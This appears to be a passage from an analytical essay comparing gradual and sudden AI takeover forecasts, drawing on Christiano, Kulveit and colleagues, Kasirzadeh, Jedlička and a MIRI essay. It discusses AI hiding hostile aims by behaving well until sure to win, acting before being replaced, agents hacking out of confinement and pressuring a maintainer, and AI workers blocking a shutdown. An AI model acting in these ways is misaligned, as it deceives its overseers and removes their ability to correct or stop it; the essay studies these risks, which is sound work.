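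The oil comparison offers some support for the argument, but it has exceptions. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a healthy democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong. Retired people in many countries do little paid work but still have a lot of political influence because they vote. So people don't automatically lose their say when they stop being economically useful. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs human soldiers and officials, and that working people run the institutions that protect pensioners. No country has ever been able to do without its people entirely, so historical examples can't settle whether people would keep their influence if one could.

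Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one institution makes up for another's failure, the problem only moves, because the second institution is also becoming less responsive to people for its own reasons. If people lost their wages, for instance, the state could pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for money and the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

People might also hope to keep their influence by owning the machines. Suppose people own 90 percent of the world's wealth and it grows by 5 percent a year, while AI-run businesses that nobody controls hold the other 10 percent and grow by 10 percent a year. After 50 years people are more than 11 times as rich, but they own only 47 percent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy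 until some people can't afford necessities. The 50-year example depends on businesses that nobody controls, which the law could forbid. But owners who follow their AI's advice on everything might not have much more control in practice.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulation of smaller harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, caused by one abrupt event, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms wear down society's ability to recover until an event it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Similarly, a power grid with 15 percent spare capacity can survive losing a plant that supplies 10 percent of its power. If years of neglect have cut the reserve to 5 percent, the same loss causes a blackout.

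Her illustration is set in 2040, when fake videos have ruined public debate, insecure household devices give criminals a way into everything, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that nobody trusts can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

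Kulveit and colleagues describe a quite different future from Kasirzadeh's, one that could be rich, orderly and almost free of crime. Growing distrust and more frequent blackouts would be evidence for Kasirzadeh's account, while excellent public services that no voter could change would better fit the account Kulveit and colleagues give.

The weakest step in Kasirzadeh's argument is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 demonstrated. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but the world economy recovered from it. She also leaves open how much accumulated harm would be too much, which makes her hypothesis hard to test before a collapse.

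### Three meanings of "more realistic"

Christiano offered his account as a "more realistic picture" of catastrophe, and many people who prefer the gradual forecast describe it in similar terms. They could mean that a gradual loss of control is more probable, that it will probably happen sooner, or that it is closer to what we already observe. One of these claims could easily be true without the others.

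Suppose a house stands 100 metres from a sea cliff that loses two metres a year, so erosion will reach it in 50 years. Each year there is also a 2 percent chance that a flood will destroy the house, though nobody alive has seen such a flood. The chance of at least one in those 50 years is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. The owner can watch the erosion happening, but a flood is more likely to destroy the house first.

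The gradual forecast fits current observations fairly well. Shops already let agents set prices, and armies already use AI to choose targets. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face look more like the beginning of a takeover. The evidence for both forecasts covers only early steps. Nobody has seen a country permanently lose control of its government to AI by either route, so there is little evidence about which route is more likely to lead to that outcome.

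"Gradual" describes how people lose control more than how long it takes. In the comments under Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that the wording obscured the robot armies that would eventually seize control. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps only about a year after things started going badly wrong, because he expected AI to be advancing extremely fast by then. An onlooker might barely notice the gradual phase. Someone who accepts the gradual forecast therefore has no particular reason to expect more time.

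The probability of this outcome is the hardest part of the argument to judge. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes the Earth to AI and dies out as a result. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. The estimate is his personal judgement, and a reader could accept either the percentage or the dates without the other. Evidence that companies are delegating more decisions to AI would support only the claim that humanity is ceding control, not the claim that it will die out as a result.

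A fair comparison of probabilities also requires outcomes of similar severity. People will almost certainly lose some influence to AI, which is much more likely than one AI conquering the world but also much less severe. It is more useful to compare gradual loss of control with conquest by one AI as ways for people to become permanently unable to change course. Even these two don't cover every possibility. Wei Dai, another commenter on the post, worried that readers would remember one vivid story and overlook the others. He offered several more, including propaganda so effective that it makes everyone practically insane.

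### The older case against a sudden takeover

Some people prefer the gradual forecast mainly because they find a sudden takeover implausible. Well before 2026, sceptics of a sudden takeover cited the speed of research, the difficulty of building weapons and the limits of manipulation. Results from 2026 have weakened some of these objections but had little effect on others.

Sceptics argued that more intelligence would not speed up science much. The number of scientists has grown enormously since 1950 without an obvious matching acceleration, perhaps because researchers also need instruments, data and the right earlier ideas. The sceptics also dismissed the comparison with AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, because research can't be done that way.

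In mathematics, this objection now looks wrong. A proof checker gives a system something close to AlphaZero's quick feedback, and one system settled a long-open conjecture on the third day of a run. The objection is also weaker for AI research, since Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The objection remains strong wherever answers come from slow experiments. For example, GPT-5 needed six months and a lot of human help to improve one laboratory recipe.

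The objection about weapons has held up better. An aircraft carrier takes roughly a decade to build, a chip factory costs billions, and a new weapon usually needs testing before anyone can rely on it. Cyberweapons are the clear exception, because an agent can build and test them on a computer. Butterick (2026), a lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, thinks predictions of AI catastrophe are too rooted in science fiction. Yet in *Big AI to humanity* he calls the idea of AI hacking its way out of confinement plausible and says it is already happening.

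On manipulation, sceptics pointed out that leaders such as Napoleon won followers through their presence and victories. They argued that an AI at a keyboard would have to rely on bribes and threats, and that it wasn't clear how it would learn to manage people at all. General-purpose models have since interviewed and hired shop staff, and one invented several identities to put pressure on a software maintainer, so models can pick up at least some of these skills. But the maintainer still refused, and journalists easily manipulated another agent into giving away its stock. Deceiving one stranger is also much easier than winning the loyalty of an army.

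The gradual argument avoids most of these difficulties, because a company provides the laboratory, a government provides the weapons, and employees follow the AI's instructions when their employer tells them to. This is a good reason to think gradual loss of control is more probable than conquest by a lone agent, provided that people would keep handing over control for years.

### Would people let it happen?

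The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that they would. In August he criticised both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for treating the public as onlookers. He argues that in their scenarios each change reinforces the next and nothing counteracts them. He also thinks they assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States already have very different rules.

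Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, activists have gone on hunger strike, and saboteurs have tried to corrupt the data that companies use for training. He expects some people to resist more as they feel their freedom shrinking. Fear of very powerful AI might even cause a political upheaval before such AI exists, which could stop it from being built. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

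He doesn't expect everyone to resist. People whose jobs depend on AI companies might defend them, and others might become attached to the machines. He cites a study in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak. He therefore predicts conflict among people as much as between people and AI.

The criticism is partly unfair. Christiano expected large popular movements for reform, though he thought they would be badly directed and that any country that really slowed down would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues discuss how to strengthen human control and warn that if only some countries limit AI, the strongest economies may be the ones where people have the least power. But Jedlička is right that they don't explain very well why resistance should fail in every country. Uneven adoption would also give cautious countries a chance to learn from the others' mistakes.

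Not all of his examples support his argument. The Luddites lost after the British government sent troops against them and made breaking machines punishable by death. The writers won limits on how studios could use AI, but they did so by withholding work that the studios still needed. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of power.

The disagreement therefore depends a lot on when people resist. Suppose AI does a share *D* of a country's essential work. Anger grows with *D*, while workers' power to disrupt things shrinks with it, so the pressure they can exert is roughly proportional to

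*D* × (1 − *D*).

The formula gives 0.09 when AI does 10 percent of the work, 0.25 at 50 percent, and 0.09 again at 90 percent. This implies that people have the best chance of reversing course about halfway through, and that by 90 percent the public is angrier than it was at 10 percent but no more likely to succeed. The formula leaves out voting, which doesn't depend on having a job. If elections still decide who runs the country, people could reverse course much later than the formula suggests.

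Jedlička accepts that the future could follow the gradual forecast for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that AI systems might attempt a takeover regardless of public debate. His argument is a good reason to doubt a smooth loss of control, but it doesn't make a sudden takeover less likely.

### Would a hostile AI wait?

Another objection is that a hostile AI would be foolish to take power gradually and in full view. Many people already distrust AI, so they would try to stop a system that was visibly gaining control. The AI would do better to behave well for years and strike only when it was sure to win.

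This objection does not apply to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which does not depend on an AI having a plan. An ordering system can gain authority over a company's purchases without having any goals, because the staff stop checking it. The objection is also compatible with a gradual start, since people would keep giving the hostile AI more to do while it behaved well. Christiano expects roughly this of systems that seek influence.

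Waiting would be risky for the AI, too. Companies replace their models often, and the successor might not share its aims. If a model had a 10 percent chance of being withdrawn each month, its chance of lasting a year would be only about 28 percent. Such a model might act early and fail, which would at least warn people. The agents in the July attack were impatient, but that doesn't rule out patience in other models, because a model that was waiting would look just like a well-behaved one.

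Shulman expected an extreme outcome for a different reason. He thought the halfway stage in Christiano's account was unstable. If people had reasonably trustworthy AI, they would use it to build better AI and to undo the damage, including the harm from social media that maximises clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything else. He could also imagine a mixed outcome in which AI had taken over the United States and China but Japan still controlled its own machines.

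Earlier in the same exchange, Christiano told Shulman that he considered near misses the most realistic failures. He thought people would more likely than not solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected them to have solved most of it, so their systems would not cause obvious disasters, such as killing people, until quite late. Someone who thinks current methods for controlling AI barely work should therefore give less weight to the long period in his story before any obvious disaster.

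### Institutions that set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject the idea that AI's abilities alone will determine what happens. On 10 November the three researchers announced STABL, a non-profit that will study what slows AI's effects on society. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow that transformation. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves high on both axes, while people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle are high on the first and low on the second.

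They consider AI a transformative technology, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the speed of progress in AI's abilities. They think established institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They also want defences to rely much more on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, and treat alignment as only part of the answer.

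Two of the critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, had laid the basis for their criticism in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but were still tools, and opposed treating AI as a separate species with a will of its own.

This view differs from the takeover forecast mainly about speed. If a hospital needs years to change how it works, even a very capable new model can't transform medicine in a week. The view differs less obviously from the gradual forecast, because both are about institutions. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push institutions into giving up human control, while Kapoor and colleagues think reformed institutions can keep working for people. Both groups could be right about the speed of change and still disagree about where it leads, because institutions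 can slip beyond anyone's control slowly.

Removing bottlenecks can also conflict with keeping people in charge. *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) relays an example in which AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is whether to redesign the trials. A redesign could get medicines to patients sooner, but if it worked by letting AI approve the results, it would also be a small step towards the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Neely, a consultant, accepts that organisations that redesign themselves in a hurry can lose controls they later want back. He adds that doing nothing isn't neutral either, because staff will use the tools anyway.

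The evidence on how fast institutions adopt AI is mixed. The Pentagon's trouble with autonomous drones fits the view that institutions slow adoption, but its quick adoption of AI for office work doesn't. Institutions may therefore do less to slow a gradual loss of control than a sudden one, because an official can hand a decision to AI without any new hardware.

### When gradual delegation leads to a sudden takeover

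A gradual loss of control can be followed by a sudden one. In Christiano's version, companies and governments automate more and more of their work, and the systems behave well because good behaviour earns them more responsibility. Eventually people couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. From then on, any systems that seek influence gain more by breaking the rules than by following them.

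Christiano expects the final loss of control to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when society is already weak. A few AI systems would fail or misbehave, creating conditions that other systems never encountered in training, and the failures would spread. Control could also be lost without visible destruction. A general might find that automated forces ignore an order, and any response would depend on similar automated systems.

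Relying on one model would make this much worse. Suppose 20 hospitals each use a different AI system, and each system has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 happen on the same day is practically zero. If all the hospitals use the same model, a shared flaw could raise that chance to as much as 1 percent. An agent trying to cause the failure would also need to corrupt only one model.

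*Takeover Not Required*, an essay in MIRI's series of individual authors' views, argues that an AI would not need to seize important systems because people would already have connected it to them. The most dangerous AI will probably be the most capable one, and customers give the most capable AI the most work. This is persuasive for models on sale, but less so for a company's secret internal model, which would first have to escape or win control of the company. The argument is striking coming from MIRI, the institute most closely associated with the idea of a sudden takeover.

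By the time people wanted to switch such a system off, they might depend on it too much to do so. In the essay's example, a hospital uses AI to save 200 patients a week instead of 100, so removing the AI would mean losing 100 more patients a week. The more the AI improves results, the more people would lose by going back, and the stronger the evidence of danger they would need before they acted. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating to 100 billion AI workers and then changing their minds. By then, nearly all the workers in the world would be AIs that opposed the change, and together they could prevent it.

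The essay calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option. It cites a 1931 proposal, considered by the American government, to cut the nation's power for two minutes in honour of Thomas Edison. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and the country settled for dimming the lights voluntarily. But in the spring of 2020, governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks because of COVID-19, at far greater cost. So a drastic shutdown is possible when the danger is visible, but it would be much harder against an AI that still seemed to be working well. Christiano also warns that if people fix small failures quickly, they may never see a convincing medium-sized failure.

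If this mixed path is plausible, evidence of gradual delegation is also evidence that a later takeover is more likely. Suppose a takeover attempt has a 1 percent chance of success in a world where people still run the armies and power grids, and a 20 percent chance in one where AI runs them. If the two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance of success is 10.5 percent, and about 95 percent of that comes from the world where AI runs them. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever delegation makes a takeover much easier.

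It also means that people can test whether they can manage without AI before any AI turns against them. An army can run an exercise with its AI switched off, and a power company can practise operating its grid by hand. If they fail in a planned exercise, they would probably fail in an emergency too.
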